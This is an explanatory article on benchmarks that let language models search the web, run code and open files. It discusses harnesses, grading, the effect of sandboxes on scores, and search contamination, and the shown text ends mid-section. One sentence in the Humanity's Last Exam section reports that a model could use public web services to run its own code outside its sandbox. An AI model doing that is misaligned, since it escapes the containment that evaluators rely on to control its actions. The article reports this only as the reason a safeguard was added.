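# Language-model benchmarks with web search, code execution and file access: what they measure and how far they allow models to be compared

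## What is a benchmark with a sandbox, and how does one test run work?

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of marking the results. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers and buyers use them to compare models. A language model on its own takes in text, and often images, and produces text, so the simplest benchmark gives it a question and marks the reply. Many newer benchmarks also give the model a computer, which it can use to search the web, run programs, open the task's files and look at pictures before answering. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) counts a test as an agent evaluation when the model works on a hard problem, such as debugging software, by using tools over many turns and reacting to what they return.

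These tool-augmented benchmarks now weigh heavily in public rankings. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks models by an index of nine benchmarks. Six of them let the model use tools and together make up 70% of the index, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* as of November 2026.

### The parts of a test

The model is the trained network, which can only produce output such as text. It works as an agent when it proceeds in steps, calling tools and reading their results until it declares the task finished. A tool call is a short block of text in an agreed format that gives the name of a tool and its inputs, such as "web search" and a query. The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the software that connects the model to its tools. It builds the prompt, finds tool calls in the model's output, executes them, adds the results to the conversation and stops the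 run at a preset limit.

Commands run inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. It is usually a container, a sealed-off Linux system that a server can create in moments and delete afterwards. The sandbox protects the evaluator's machines and gives every attempt the same starting state. A grader, which may be a script, a second language model or a person, then scores the finished work.

People use the word "agent" for either the model at work or the model plus its harness. *Messier* (2026), a corpus of agent runs from many benchmarks, defines it as the combination, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and model together. The broader term "configuration" covers the model, harness, sandbox, web access and budget, which together produce the score.

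A closed-book test has far fewer parts. For example, Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard academic questions, without tools. The model receives one question with a standard instruction and writes an explanation, an answer and a confidence score. A second model then compares the answer with the reference. Each question takes one call to each model, and the tested model can use only what it learned in training and what it can work out in its own text. With a sandbox, the same model might use forty calls on one task and might need a web page published last week to find the answer.

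### One run from start to finish

An invented task concerns the three-branch library service of a town called Westmere. It reads: "The spreadsheet loans.xlsx lists loans by branch for 2022 to 2024. Using official population figures, work out loans per resident for each year. Submit a stacked bar chart by branch as chart.png, and state which year had the highest figure."

The harness starts a fresh container, copies loans.xlsx into it and sends the model a first prompt. The prompt contains the general rules, a description of each tool, the task and the file's path, but not the spreadsheet's contents, so the model has to open the file itself.

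In its first turn, the model writes a few lines of Python that print the sheet. The harness runs them in the container and appends the printed rows to the conversation. The model then uses the search tool to look up Westmere's population and gets a handful of titles, web addresses and one-line descriptions, none of which contains the figures. It fetches one of the results, the statistics office's page, which lists 20,000 residents in 2022, 21,000 in 2023 and 24,000 in 2024. In the fourth turn, it writes a program that adds up the loans, divides by population and draws the chart. The program prints 8.4, 8.6 and 7.6 loans per resident.

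The model opens the chart with the image viewer and sees four branches in the legend: North, South, Harbour and "Total". The program counted the spreadsheet's row of totals as a branch, so every bar is twice its proper height. The model drops the row and runs the program again. The town lent 84,000, 90,300 and 91,200 items in the three years, which gives 4.2, 4.3 and 3.8 per resident. The model looks at the chart again, then ends the run after eight turns by calling the finish tool with a short summary, the year 2023 and the path of the chart.

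*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes this loop in a compact notation. At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ. Its context is the whole history so far, cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), and it chooses the next action with probability π(aₜ | cₜ). In the library task, o₁ is the opening prompt, a₁ the program that prints the sheet and o₂ the printed rows. The only information the model has about the run is what cₜ contains. It can write notes to a file, but it has to read the file again to use them. A long run therefore fills the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once, and the harness needs some rule for what to drop.

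A run can end without a finish call if the agent runs out of turns or time, and benchmarks grade such runs differently. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, Artificial Analysis grades the code as it stood when time ran out. On GDPval-AA, the firm's office-work test, the agent fails if it never submits its work through the finish tool, even if the files in the sandbox are good.

In the library example, the model would have named the right year even if it had never looked at its chart, because doubling every figure still leaves 2023 as the highest year. A grader that compares only the final answer with "2023" would therefore give full marks to a run with a wrong chart. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the record of everything the agent wrote and received, from the outcome, the state of the environment afterwards. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is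 whether the reservation exists in the database.

Many benchmarks therefore inspect what the agent left behind. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which runs realistic workflows under different harnesses, divides each task into modules and scores it as

Q = g · (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ).

Each xⱼ is 1 if module j passes all its checks and 0 otherwise, the weights wⱼ add up to 1, and g drops to 0 if the agent did something forbidden, such as tampering with a protected file. In one of its tasks, where the agent cleans up sales data, three modules pass and the reporting module, with a weight of 0.21, fails, so the run earns 0.79. Scripts can do this kind of checking cheaply and identically every time, but they do badly on work with many acceptable versions. A script can't list every correct bar chart, for example, so a person or a model with a marking scheme usually has to grade the chart.

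### The usual tools

Artificial Analysis' *Stirrup* (2025) announced the open-source harness that the firm uses for several of its benchmarks. The harness is a convenient example because the firm publishes its settings in detail. According to Artificial Analysis' *Core Concepts*, each tool in Stirrup has a name, a description, a definition of the permitted inputs, and a function that does the work. The model receives only the first three. One of the benchmarks run on Stirrup is GDPval-AA, whose tasks come from 44 occupations. One task, shown in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, is to produce a touring band's stage plot as a one-page PDF. The harness provides six tools for this benchmark.

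Web search sends a query to the Brave search engine and returns the top five results, each with its title, address and description. Other harnesses use other engines. *inspect ai.tool*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, lists some search services that work with any model and others that work only with their own developer's models, so two models tested "with web search" may use different services.

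Web fetch takes one address and returns the page's main content as plain formatted text, without menus and layout. The library run needed both search, to find candidate pages, and fetch, to read them.

The shell, which executes code, is the most general tool. The model sends a command, and the harness returns the command's output, any error messages and a code for success or failure. The model can use the shell to run Python, convert documents, unpack archives and draw charts with the software already in the container. Agents can make mistakes if they overlook two rules. Each command runs independently, so changing folders in one command does not affect the next, and the harness stops any command after ten minutes.

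Many coding harnesses add a file editor, a tool that reads a file or replaces a passage in it. A sample coding task from Anthropic names separate read and edit tools. The GDPval-AA set-up has no such tool, and the model edits files with shell commands.

The image viewer loads a picture from the sandbox and passes it to the model as an image, shrunk to at most one megapixel. Only models that accept images get this tool. A text-only model would have had to find the "Total" bar in the library chart by rechecking its code or numbers.

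The agent ends the run by calling the finish tool, which requires a summary and the paths of the files it is submitting. Another tool lets the agent abandon the task and give a reason. Under the instructions, it may do so only if the task is impossible.

Stirrup's other settings concern the number of turns and memory. A turn is one message from the model plus any tool calls it contains. The default limit is 30 turns, but GDPval-AA allows 250, and the harness shows the model how many remain as the limit approaches. When the conversation passes 70% of the context window, the harness prompts the model to summarise the state of the work, then deletes the earlier turns and keeps the task and the summary. The model loses any detail missing from the summary unless it is saved in a file. The firm also runs AA-Briefcase, an offline variant with 500 turns, in which the agent has only the documents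 of a simulated office project.

### Where such tests came from

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only web browser. At each step the model received a written summary of the current state, including the question and the page in view, and had to reply with one command from a short list: search, click a link, find text, scroll, quote a passage or stop. Any other reply did nothing but still used up one of the permitted actions. Browsing ended when the model issued the stop command or hit a limit, and the model then wrote its answer from the passages it had quoted. GPT-3 did not know the command format, so the team collected about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. The team also collected about 21,500 judgments of which of two answers was better. Judges preferred the best model's answers to those of the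 human demonstrators 56% of the time.

WebGPT needed special training to use its tools, but a year later Yao and colleagues showed that prompting could be enough. They gave Google's PaLM model a few worked examples that alternate between a written thought, an action and an observation. The model could search Wikipedia for an entry, look up a phrase on the page, or finish with an answer. A thought only adds text to the context, such as a plan or a better search term. On a fact-checking test, the method reached 60.9% accuracy, against 56.3% for the same model reasoning without Wikipedia. On questions that combine several articles, it scored slightly lower than the model without Wikipedia, at 27.4% against 29.4%. In 23% of the failures the team examined on those questions, the search had returned nothing useful. Stirrup today runs recognisably the same loop of thought, action and observation.

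*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) is intended as a general test for assistants with tools. It contains 466 questions that are conceptually simple for a person but tedious, each with one short correct answer. One asks for the enrolment count of a particular clinical trial as listed on a US government website (the answer is 90). Another comes with a spreadsheet of a fast-food chain's sales and asks for the total without drinks (the answer is $89,706.00). Level 1 questions need at most one tool and no more than five steps, Level 2 questions need several tools and roughly five to ten steps, and Level 3 questions may need any number of either. Two further annotators independently answered each question to check that it had only one defensible answer. After this check, 68% of the questions were left unchanged, and the team repaired or removed the rest. Answers are marked automatically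 by near-exact match. The marking does not assess how a model reached its answer, a limitation that Mialon and colleagues acknowledge.

In 2023, human annotators answered 92% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 with plugins, the tools then available in ChatGPT, answered 15%. GPT-4 scored at most 30% on the easiest level and 0% on the hardest. It also had human help, because the researchers picked the plugins by hand for each question.

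The gap has since closed. The official GAIA leaderboard lists an entry from 3 June 2026 that scored 93.36% on the questions whose answers the organisers withhold, with 87.76% on Level 3. The organisers have shut the parallel leaderboard for the public questions, calling it "no longer informative". But the 93.36% came from a research team's system that combines four models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and a small Nvidia model that directs the work. Steel.dev, which tracks agent leaderboards, notes that most top GAIA entries are such ensembles and that their scores usually cannot be credited to one model.

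### A score belongs to a configuration

A closed-book score comes close to being a fact about a model. With tools, more things produce the number, and it helps to write them out:

S = f(M, H, E, B, T)

M is the model, including its version and reasoning setting. H is the harness. E is the environment, which includes the sandbox, its installed software and machine resources, and any web access. B is the budget of turns, time and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). T is the task, with its files and grader. The same agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so f is best read as an expected score, and a benchmark result as an estimate of the average of f over all the tasks.

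Several recent papers use narrower versions of this formula. *When Agents Fail* (2026) treats the harness as an operation applied to the model, H[M], and keeps the environment and the success criteria outside it. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) uses S(m, c, j), for model, scaffold and scorer, and criticizes the common practice of fixing one scaffold and one scorer for a leaderboard, then presenting the result as a property of the model alone. Fixing them does make the comparison cleaner, because if two models share H, E, B and T, any gap in their expected scores comes from the models. But this is the gap under that harness and budget, and another harness could widen or reverse it.

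The comparison is much weaker when several parts of the setup change at once, such as when each developer reports results for its own model in its own harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) objects that such scores are published with the model's name but without the rest of the setup. A Princeton team ran 14 models on GAIA's 165 public questions for the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), using two harnesses. The team's *GAIA Benchmark* page lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 64.2% in one harness and 35.8% in the other, with the same high reasoning setting.

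## How much do scores change when the same model gets a sandbox?

The direct way to measure the effect of a sandbox is to give a model the same questions twice, once with only a prompt and once with a computer. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) reports this comparison for seven models in six subjects, none of them programming. With the computer, scores rose by as much as 15.5 points and fell by as much as 13.5, and the top-scoring model changed in two subjects.

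### Seven models with and without a computer

In the direct mode, the model answered straight from the prompt. In the sandbox mode, it worked in a Linux container with Python, some scientific libraries and a network connection. It had a shell, a file editor and a command to end the run. It had no search tool, but it could download pages and install software through the shell. A run could last up to 100 turns, and the model had to save its final answer in a file.

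The mathematics test was the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school olympiad with 30 problems, each attempted 16 times. Physics had 650 undergraduate problems, chemistry 450 multiple-choice questions and biomedicine 500 expert-level medical questions. The long-document test had 100 questions, each attempted four times, about sets of documents that average roughly 100,000 tokens. Instruction following had 300 requests with conditions that a script can check. In one run, the model had to write three sentences about medieval history with equal character counts and no words in common.

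Each cell gives the score without the sandbox, the score with it and the change in percentage points.

| Model | Mathematics | Biomedicine | Physics | Long documents | Chemistry | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.6 → 92.2 (+6.6) | 37.0 → 38.0 (+1.0) | 46.7 → 52.5 (+5.8) | 60.5 → 61.8 (+1.3) | 83.3 → 84.4 (+1.1) | 59.3 → 72.0 (+12.7) |
| GPT-5 | 87.8 → 97.9 (+10.1) | 55.8 → 49.0 (−6.8) | 41.0 → 45.8 (+4.8) | 66.3 → 66.8 (+0.5) | 81.1 → 81.6 (+0.5) | 71.3 → 78.3 (+7.0) |
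| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.8 → 97.7 (+7.9) | 38.8 → 41.6 (+2.8) | 37.6 → 45.2 (+7.6) | 60.8 → 63.8 (+3.0) | 76.7 → 77.8 (+1.1) | 60.3 → 74.7 (+14.4) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 71.3 → 76.3 (+5.0) | 26.2 → 28.2 (+2.0) | 30.3 → 35.8 (+5.5) | 52.3 → 58.5 (+6.2) | 54.0 → 68.4 (+14.4) | 73.0 → 61.3 (−11.7) |
| Kimi K2 | 90.2 → 94.4 (+4.2) | 40.4 → 35.4 (−5.0) | 40.6 → 42.3 (+1.7) | 60.3 → 61.8 (+1.5) | 74.4 → 77.6 (+3.2) | 65.0 → 68.7 (+3.7) |
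| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 26.0 → 41.5 (+15.5) | 14.4 → 18.2 (+3.8) | 23.9 → 28.9 (+5.0) | 24.6 → 23.9 (−0.7) | 48.7 → 54.0 (+5.3) | 34.7 → 40.3 (+5.6) |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.0 → 32.5 (−13.5) | 10.2 → 9.4 (−0.8) | 22.9 → 25.6 (+2.7) | 8.6 → 10.5 (+1.9) | 56.4 → 49.3 (−7.1) | 33.7 → 29.0 (−4.7) |

The sandbox raises most of the strong models' scores, but Cheng and colleagues overstate their results when they write that these models gain consistently in all the domains. Without Qwen3-4B, the six remaining models have 36 pairs of scores, and the sandbox score is higher in 32 of them. Only Claude and DeepSeek gain in every subject. The average change for the six models is +8.2 points in mathematics but −0.4 in biomedicine, where GPT-5 and Kimi K2 lose 6.8 and 5.0 points.

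Some of these changes could be due to chance. With 500 questions answered once in each mode, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of roughly 3 points if the runs are treated as independent samples. By that estimate, GPT-5's loss in biomedicine is probably real, but Kimi K2's loss and the gains of one or two points there are doubtful. MiniMax-M2's loss in instruction following is 35 of the 300 requests, or about three standard errors. The requests themselves are also unlikely to explain it, since Claude and DeepSeek gained more than 12 points on the same ones.

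When Cheng and colleagues analyse how models use the sandbox, they define strong models as those that do better with it than without it, so strong models benefit by definition. Qwen3-Coder counts as strong, although without tools it solves far fewer of the mathematics problems than the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-Coder is specialised in code, so its gains from the sandbox probably reflect skill with shells and files more than skill at mathematics.

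A small net change in score can also hide many gains and losses. If a model with tools correctly answers G questions it missed without them, and misses L it had answered correctly, its score on N questions changes by (G − L)/N, which can be near zero even when G and L are both large. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a test in which agents run a water chemistry simulator, counts gains and losses separately. Among questions where the simulator's output was short, GPT-5.2 with tools missed half of those it had answered correctly without them, compared with 9.1% for Claude Sonnet. The paper attributes these losses to how each model behaved in the tool loop.

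### The sandbox changes the ranking

In mathematics, Kimi K2 leads GPT-5 by 2.4 points without the sandbox. With it, GPT-5 gains 10.1 points and Kimi K2 gains 4.2, so GPT-5 finishes 3.5 points ahead and Kimi K2 drops from first to third. The two Qwen models at the bottom also swap places. GPT-5's new lead over DeepSeek is 0.2 points, or about one attempt in 480, which is too small to show which of the two is better with the sandbox.

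The ranking changes more on instruction following. MiniMax-M2 drops from first without the sandbox, at 73.0, to fifth with it, at 61.3, while Claude rises from fifth to third. GPT-5 is first with the sandbox, so someone choosing the top model would pick a different one depending on which scores they used. Both rankings are correct, but they compare different configurations, and the size of a model's lead in one mode doesn't predict whether it will lead in the other.

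Cheng and colleagues suggest using the difference in score between the two modes to measure how well a model uses a computer. The difference is informative, but it depends heavily on the model's starting score. Qwen3-Coder has the largest gain in mathematics, 15.5 points, but it had 74 points left to gain, so it removed about a fifth of its errors. GPT-5 had only 12.2 points left to gain and removed more than four-fifths of its errors, the largest share of any model compared.

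### Why the smallest model lost points

Qwen3-4B had the same tools as the other models but mostly failed to use them. Cheng and colleagues searched the recorded commands for signs of fetching outside resources, handling files, and running substantial computation such as numerical solvers or long loops. They then divided the number of these actions by the number of turns across all tasks.

| | Outside resources | Files | Computation | Turns per task |
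|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other six models (average) | 6.2% | 21.1% | 12.5% | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 23.7 |

Multiplying the rates by the number of turns gives about 1.6 computing actions per task for the other models and 0.7 for Qwen3-4B, which took nearly twice as many turns. Cheng and colleagues describe the small model as wandering. This hurts its mathematics score because it could already solve 46% of the problems by reasoning in text, and with the sandbox it replaced some of that reasoning with unproductive tool calls. The counts do not prove that this explains the whole 13.5-point drop, since they cover all six subjects and the pattern search misses simple arithmetic.

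A more detailed experiment on the same family of models points the same way. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, gave Qwen3-4B school mathematics problems, most of them padded with distracting material, and a calculator as its only tool. They added the parts of the tool set-up one at a time. The model scored 85.4% when it reasoned in text. Writing the prompt in the style used for tool calls, without any tools, cost 0.6 points. Adding the full calling procedure with a dummy calculator cost another 54.2, and making the calculator work won back 21.4:

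−0.6 − 54.2 + 21.4 = −33.4.

The large middle figure probably overstates how much the procedure lowers the score, because a model that relies on a dummy calculator will also go wrong for that reason. This problem does not affect the total. In plain text, the model correctly answered about 79% of the questions it got wrong with the working calculator. When the calculator returned the problem's correct final answer whatever the model typed in, the score rose to 89.2%. So the model could call a tool and read the result, but it struggled to carry out the right series of calculations through the tool. The loss was even larger on the unpadded problems, at 39.8 points, although Zhang and colleagues present the effect as a weakness under distraction. Two bigger models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini, each lost about 15 points on the whole set.

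Weak models do not always lose. *Open, Reliable, and Collective* (2026) reports the opposite pattern with a library of ready-made tools. The weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, improved by 33% to 38% relative to its score without tools. The stronger GPT-5-mini gained little with an older toolbox, and under one agent framework it could do worse than without tools. A ready-made tool for a specific job may be easier for a model to use than an empty Linux machine.

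### Practice with tools

If Qwen3-4B lost points because it handled the sandbox badly, practice in the sandbox should help, even on unrelated material. Cheng and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to rewarded answers. They drew the tasks from encyclopaedias, fiction, news, exams, trivia and similar texts, but not from the benchmarks. They stored the texts as files, sometimes among irrelevant ones, so the model had to find what it needed. The reward depended only on the final answer. The model made 9,600 attempts during training, in 150 steps of 64.

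The team also trained versions of the model on the same tasks without a sandbox, and in a sandbox but with the texts in the prompt. These are the mathematics scores:

| Qwen3-4B | Without sandbox | With sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.3 | 35.4 |
| Trained without a sandbox | 44.0 | 32.3 |
| Trained in a sandbox, texts in the prompt | 45.4 | 33.1 |
| Trained in a sandbox, texts in files | 47.9 | 50.2 |

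After the model was trained with files, the sandbox raised its mathematics scores instead of lowering them. The average number of turns per task fell from 23.7 to 7.0, and the share of turns with real computation rose from 2.9% to 7.2%. Sandbox scores also rose from 50.7 to 59.8 in chemistry and from 28.7 to 37.7 in instruction following. In mathematics, the model gained 14.8 points with tools and 6.6 without them, so part of the improvement is general. But the version trained on the same tasks without a sandbox got slightly worse at using one. Sandbox training with the texts in the prompt also raised physics and chemistry scores by about ten points, so having to open files was not essential in every subject.

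The small untrained model's mathematics score was 5.9 points lower with the sandbox in this experiment and 13.5 points lower in the main comparison, where it fell from 46.0 to 32.5. Because the loss differs this much between experiments, 13.5 points should not be treated as a fixed property of the model.

The result makes practice with tools a confound, something other than the ability under test that moves the scores. If two developers have models that are equally good at mathematics, but only one trained its model in a shell, a mathematics test with a sandbox will favour that model. Whether this is unfair depends on the construct, the ability that the test is meant to measure. A buyer who wants calculations done on a computer has good reason to count practice with computers, but someone comparing mathematical reasoning doesn't, and the sandbox score alone can't separate reasoning from practice.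 Practice also helps less once a model is fluent with tools. The same training raised Qwen3-Coder's sandbox score in mathematics only from 42.1 to 43.5.

### Documents in the prompt or in files

For the long-document questions, the main comparison changed both access to the sandbox and the location of the documents, which were in the prompt without the sandbox and in files with it. Cheng and colleagues therefore also tested the sandbox with the documents in the prompt. With the sandbox, Claude scored 11.9 when the documents were in the prompt and 61.8 when they were in files.

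Claude scored 60.5 with no sandbox and the documents in its prompt. Giving it a sandbox with the documents as files raised the score by 1.3 points, which may be chance on 100 questions. The 50-point difference between the two sandbox setups is therefore weak evidence that file access helps. It arises because something about combining the sandbox with a very long prompt lowered Claude's score to 11.9.

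The limits on run length may be part of the reason. On this test, a sandbox run could contain at most 131,072 tokens, including the prompt, the model's output and the tool results. If the same limit applied when the documents were in the prompt, they took up about 100,000 tokens and left about 31,000 for all the work, although Claude's thinking budget was 60,000. Without the sandbox, the limit applied only to output, and Claude could write up to 64,000 tokens after reading the documents. The instructions may also have contributed, because they required the model to get its answer by running code, and code can't open a document that exists only in the prompt.

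So in this sandbox, putting long documents in files worked much better than putting them in the prompt, but this doesn't show that file access improved Claude's understanding of them. Testing that would require runs with the same room for work in each arrangement. Files are clearly useful when documents are too long to fit in the context window. But they can also lower scores. In the training experiment, the untrained Qwen3-4B scored 30.8 with the documents in its prompt and 5.8 when it had to find them in files. Even after training, it scored only 16.8 with files.

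### What the sandbox costs in tokens

Cheng and colleagues counted the tokens per question for the four models they ran on their own machines: DeepSeek, MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder. On average over the six subjects, the models used between 0.49 and 0.84 times as many tokens with the sandbox as when answering directly. Nearly all of this reduction came from the long documents. Qwen3-Coder used 102,900 tokens per question with the documents in the prompt and 12,900 when it could search the files for the relevant passages.

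In the other five subjects taken together, every model used more tokens with the sandbox: about 1.2 times as many for MiniMax-M2 and Kimi K2, 2.4 times for DeepSeek and almost 6 times for Qwen3-Coder. DeepSeek used 3,600 tokens per chemistry question without the sandbox and 22,000 with it, and its score rose by 1.1 points. There are exceptions, such as Kimi K2 in mathematics, which used 14,900 tokens per problem with the sandbox instead of 25,700 and scored higher. Even so, the sandbox would increase token use on a benchmark of mostly short questions and reduce it on one of long reports.

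The number of tokens in a run also doesn't determine how long it takes, because a model reads tokens much faster than it writes them, and between 37% and 51% of the tokens in a sandbox run came from the tools. MiniMax-M2 finished 2.2 times as many questions per minute with the sandbox as without it, while DeepSeek finished 0.6 times as many.

### What else differed between the two modes

Unlike most published scores, the comparison by Cheng and colleagues holds the model and the questions constant, but the two modes differed in their prompts as well as in access to a computer. The sandbox prompt described the model as an expert in solving problems with code, required it to write and run a program, and prohibited it from writing an answer such as "A" directly into the code. These instructions are reasonable for a physics calculation but odd for a medical question that mainly requires knowledge.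 This might help explain the losses in biomedicine, though the researchers adjusted the prompt slightly for each subject and did not test this explanation. Running the model with the sandbox's instructions but no sandbox, or with the sandbox and neutral instructions, would have helped separate the effect of the prompt from that of the sandbox.

The models in the experiment also had access to the shell, the files and the network together, so a gain in chemistry may come from a downloaded database, a calculation or both. All seven models date from 2025. Models released since then have had far more training as agents and may lose less from clumsy tool use.

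In other studies too, models given tools can also have extra work to do. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026) tested frontier models on writing code for chip design. Most of them scored lower with Linux commands than when they answered directly. But the agents received only an initial prompt, so they had to find the other files themselves, and they had to submit their work by editing a file. In several cases, models in the agent set-up did somewhat better without the tools than with them, and the study suggests that the set-up itself may add ways to fail. The lower scores therefore can't be attributed to the shell alone.

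### Comparisons with 2026 models

A tool may make no difference to a current model's score on easy tasks. Li, Ko and colleagues (*One Success Isn't Reliability*, 2026) ran recent models on HumanEval+, a test of writing short Python functions, with and without a Python interpreter. Their scores barely changed. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.73 points lower with the interpreter, and some models hardly used it.

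Hard problems that reward computation give a very different result. Zhang (2026), in *The Endless Exam*, set 69 mathematical construction problems whose best possible answers are unknown. One asks for 46 points in a square, placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. A program checks each answer and divides its quality by that of a reference solution, so an answer as good as the reference earns 1 and a better one earns more. The overall score is

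S = (100/69) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₆₉),

where rᵢ is the ratio for problem i, or 0 for an invalid answer. For 30 of the problems the reference is the best published construction, and for the other 39 it is the output of Zhang's own baseline programs. Three models attempted everything twice, the second time with code execution and web access.

| Model | Overall score, without → with tools | Average ratio on the 30 problems with published records |
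|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.9 → 143.2 | 0.76 → 0.998 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 → 180.1 | 0.57 → 0.985 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.9 → 119.4 | 0.25 → 0.961 |

All three models improved greatly, and Opus overtook Astra for first place. Luna, the weakest, went from 38% of Astra's score to 83%. Some of the gain came from giving more valid answers, which rose from 47 to 66 for Luna and from 57 to 69 for Opus. Answer quality also improved. On the 45 problems where Luna gave a valid answer both with and without the sandbox, its average ratio rose from 0.50 to 1.32.

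The new order at the top depends on a few problems. On one, about sets of strings made of the digits 0, 1 and 2, Opus earned a ratio of 27 and Astra 9. Because the score has no upper limit per problem, this one answer accounts for (100/69) × 18 ≈ 26 of the 37 points between them. Ten problems about points and triangles make up the rest, and the remaining 58 slightly favour Astra. Astra also stays ahead on the 30 problems with published records. Opus remains first if any one of the fourteen families of problems is dropped, so its lead doesn't depend solely on the one extreme answer.

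The models also ran in different harnesses, Astra and Luna in OpenAI's Codex and Opus in Anthropic's Claude Code. Without tools, each answer was limited to 128,000 output tokens, while runs with tools had a two-hour limit and no overall token limit. The looser token limit probably mattered little for Astra, which averaged about 6,500 output tokens per problem with tools. Each model made only one scored attempt per problem in each mode, so we can't tell how much the scores would vary if the test were repeated.

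On the problems with published records, tools shrank the gap between the best and the worst model from 0.51 to less than 0.04. Astra matched 29 of the 30 records and the other two models matched 23 each, but no model beat a record. With web access, the models could retrieve published constructions, and an agent that downloads a record-holding construction earns the same ratio of 1 as one that works it out.

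## What does a question test once the model may search, compute or zoom in?

A test has construct validity if its scores reflect the ability it is meant to measure. A test can miss part of that ability, as a driving test in an empty car park misses driving in traffic. It can also measure something unrelated, as a physics exam in tiny print partly tests eyesight. Psychologists call the first problem construct underrepresentation and the second construct-irrelevant variance.

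A tool can make a question a better or worse test of the intended skill. A calculator prevents arithmetic slips from lowering scores on a physics exam, but on an arithmetic exam it does the work the exam is meant to test. Using tools also requires additional skills, because the model has to decide when to use them and how to interpret the results.

| Tool | What the question tests less | What it tests more |
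|---|---|---|
| Web search and fetch | Recalling facts from training | Choosing queries, judging sources, dropping a wrong guess |
| Code | Calculating in text | Turning the problem into a program, checking its output |
| File access | Holding a long text in view | Locating the right passage |
| Image tools | Reading fine detail at a glance | Deciding where to look and what to measure |

The whole-computer comparison by Cheng and colleagues can't separate these effects. Developers' reports and some specialised benchmarks come closer to doing so, but most still test two or three tools together.

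### Search and recall

The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions, some with images, in dozens of subjects. The questions are meant to be hard even for specialists and difficult to answer with a quick internet search. Without tools, a question about an obscure enzyme tests whether the model learned the relevant facts in training and can reason from them. With search, a model that never learned the facts may still answer correctly, but it has to think of useful queries, tell good pages from bad ones and recognise when it has enough information.

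*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 as an example of how much web access can matter. Grok 4 scored 25.4% on HLE without tools and 38.6% with web access. Recent models gain less. The table adds three pairs of scores from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) and one pair for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview from a web summary titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column is the gain divided by the share of questions the model missed without tools.

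| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain | Gain as a share of earlier misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 10% |

The four Claude models' scores span 4.3 points without tools and only 1.4 with them. Perhaps the gap narrows because Fable 5.1 has already learned more of what the others have to look up. Alternatively, most of the third of the questions that the models still miss with tools may need reasoning that no web page contains, or have faulty reference answers, which would keep every model at about the same score. The scores in the table are consistent with both explanations.

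The tools also varied. For the September card, Anthropic allowed web search, web fetch, code execution and programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes a program that calls the other tools. A run could use up to one million tokens. Fetch opened only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, because internal testing had found that a model could otherwise use public web services to run its own code outside the sandbox. Mythos Preview had up to three million tokens, and its harness condensed the conversation every 50,000 tokens. Mythos Preview's 64.7% and Fable 5.1's 65.0% therefore come from different configurations and are poor evidence about which model searches better.

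All the Claude runs with tools had both code execution and search. Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of search by running one open research agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, on six sets of medical questions with and without web search.

| Question set | Search off | Search on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 92.0% | 94.9% | 2.9 |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0 |
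| HLE, 149 medical questions | 15.4% | 24.8% | 9.4 |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 12.2 |
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 14.9 |

Search adds little on sets where the model already answers about 90% of questions correctly, and much more on the two hardest sets. MedMCQA has the largest gain, but the agent retrieved a page containing the answer for nearly a quarter of its questions, so part of that gain probably came from copying. On MedXpertQA, the researchers detected such a page for 23 of 2,450 questions (about 1%). Unless their detector missed a great many, most of the 12-point gain there came from ordinary use of medical sources.

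### Searching or confirming a guess

Even when no page gives the answer away, a correct answer after a search doesn't prove that the model found it by searching. The model may have started with a guess and looked for a page that confirmed it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines this possibility, first on OpenAI's BrowseComp and then on a new benchmark. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that describe a person, place or thing through obscure clues and normally require long browsing.

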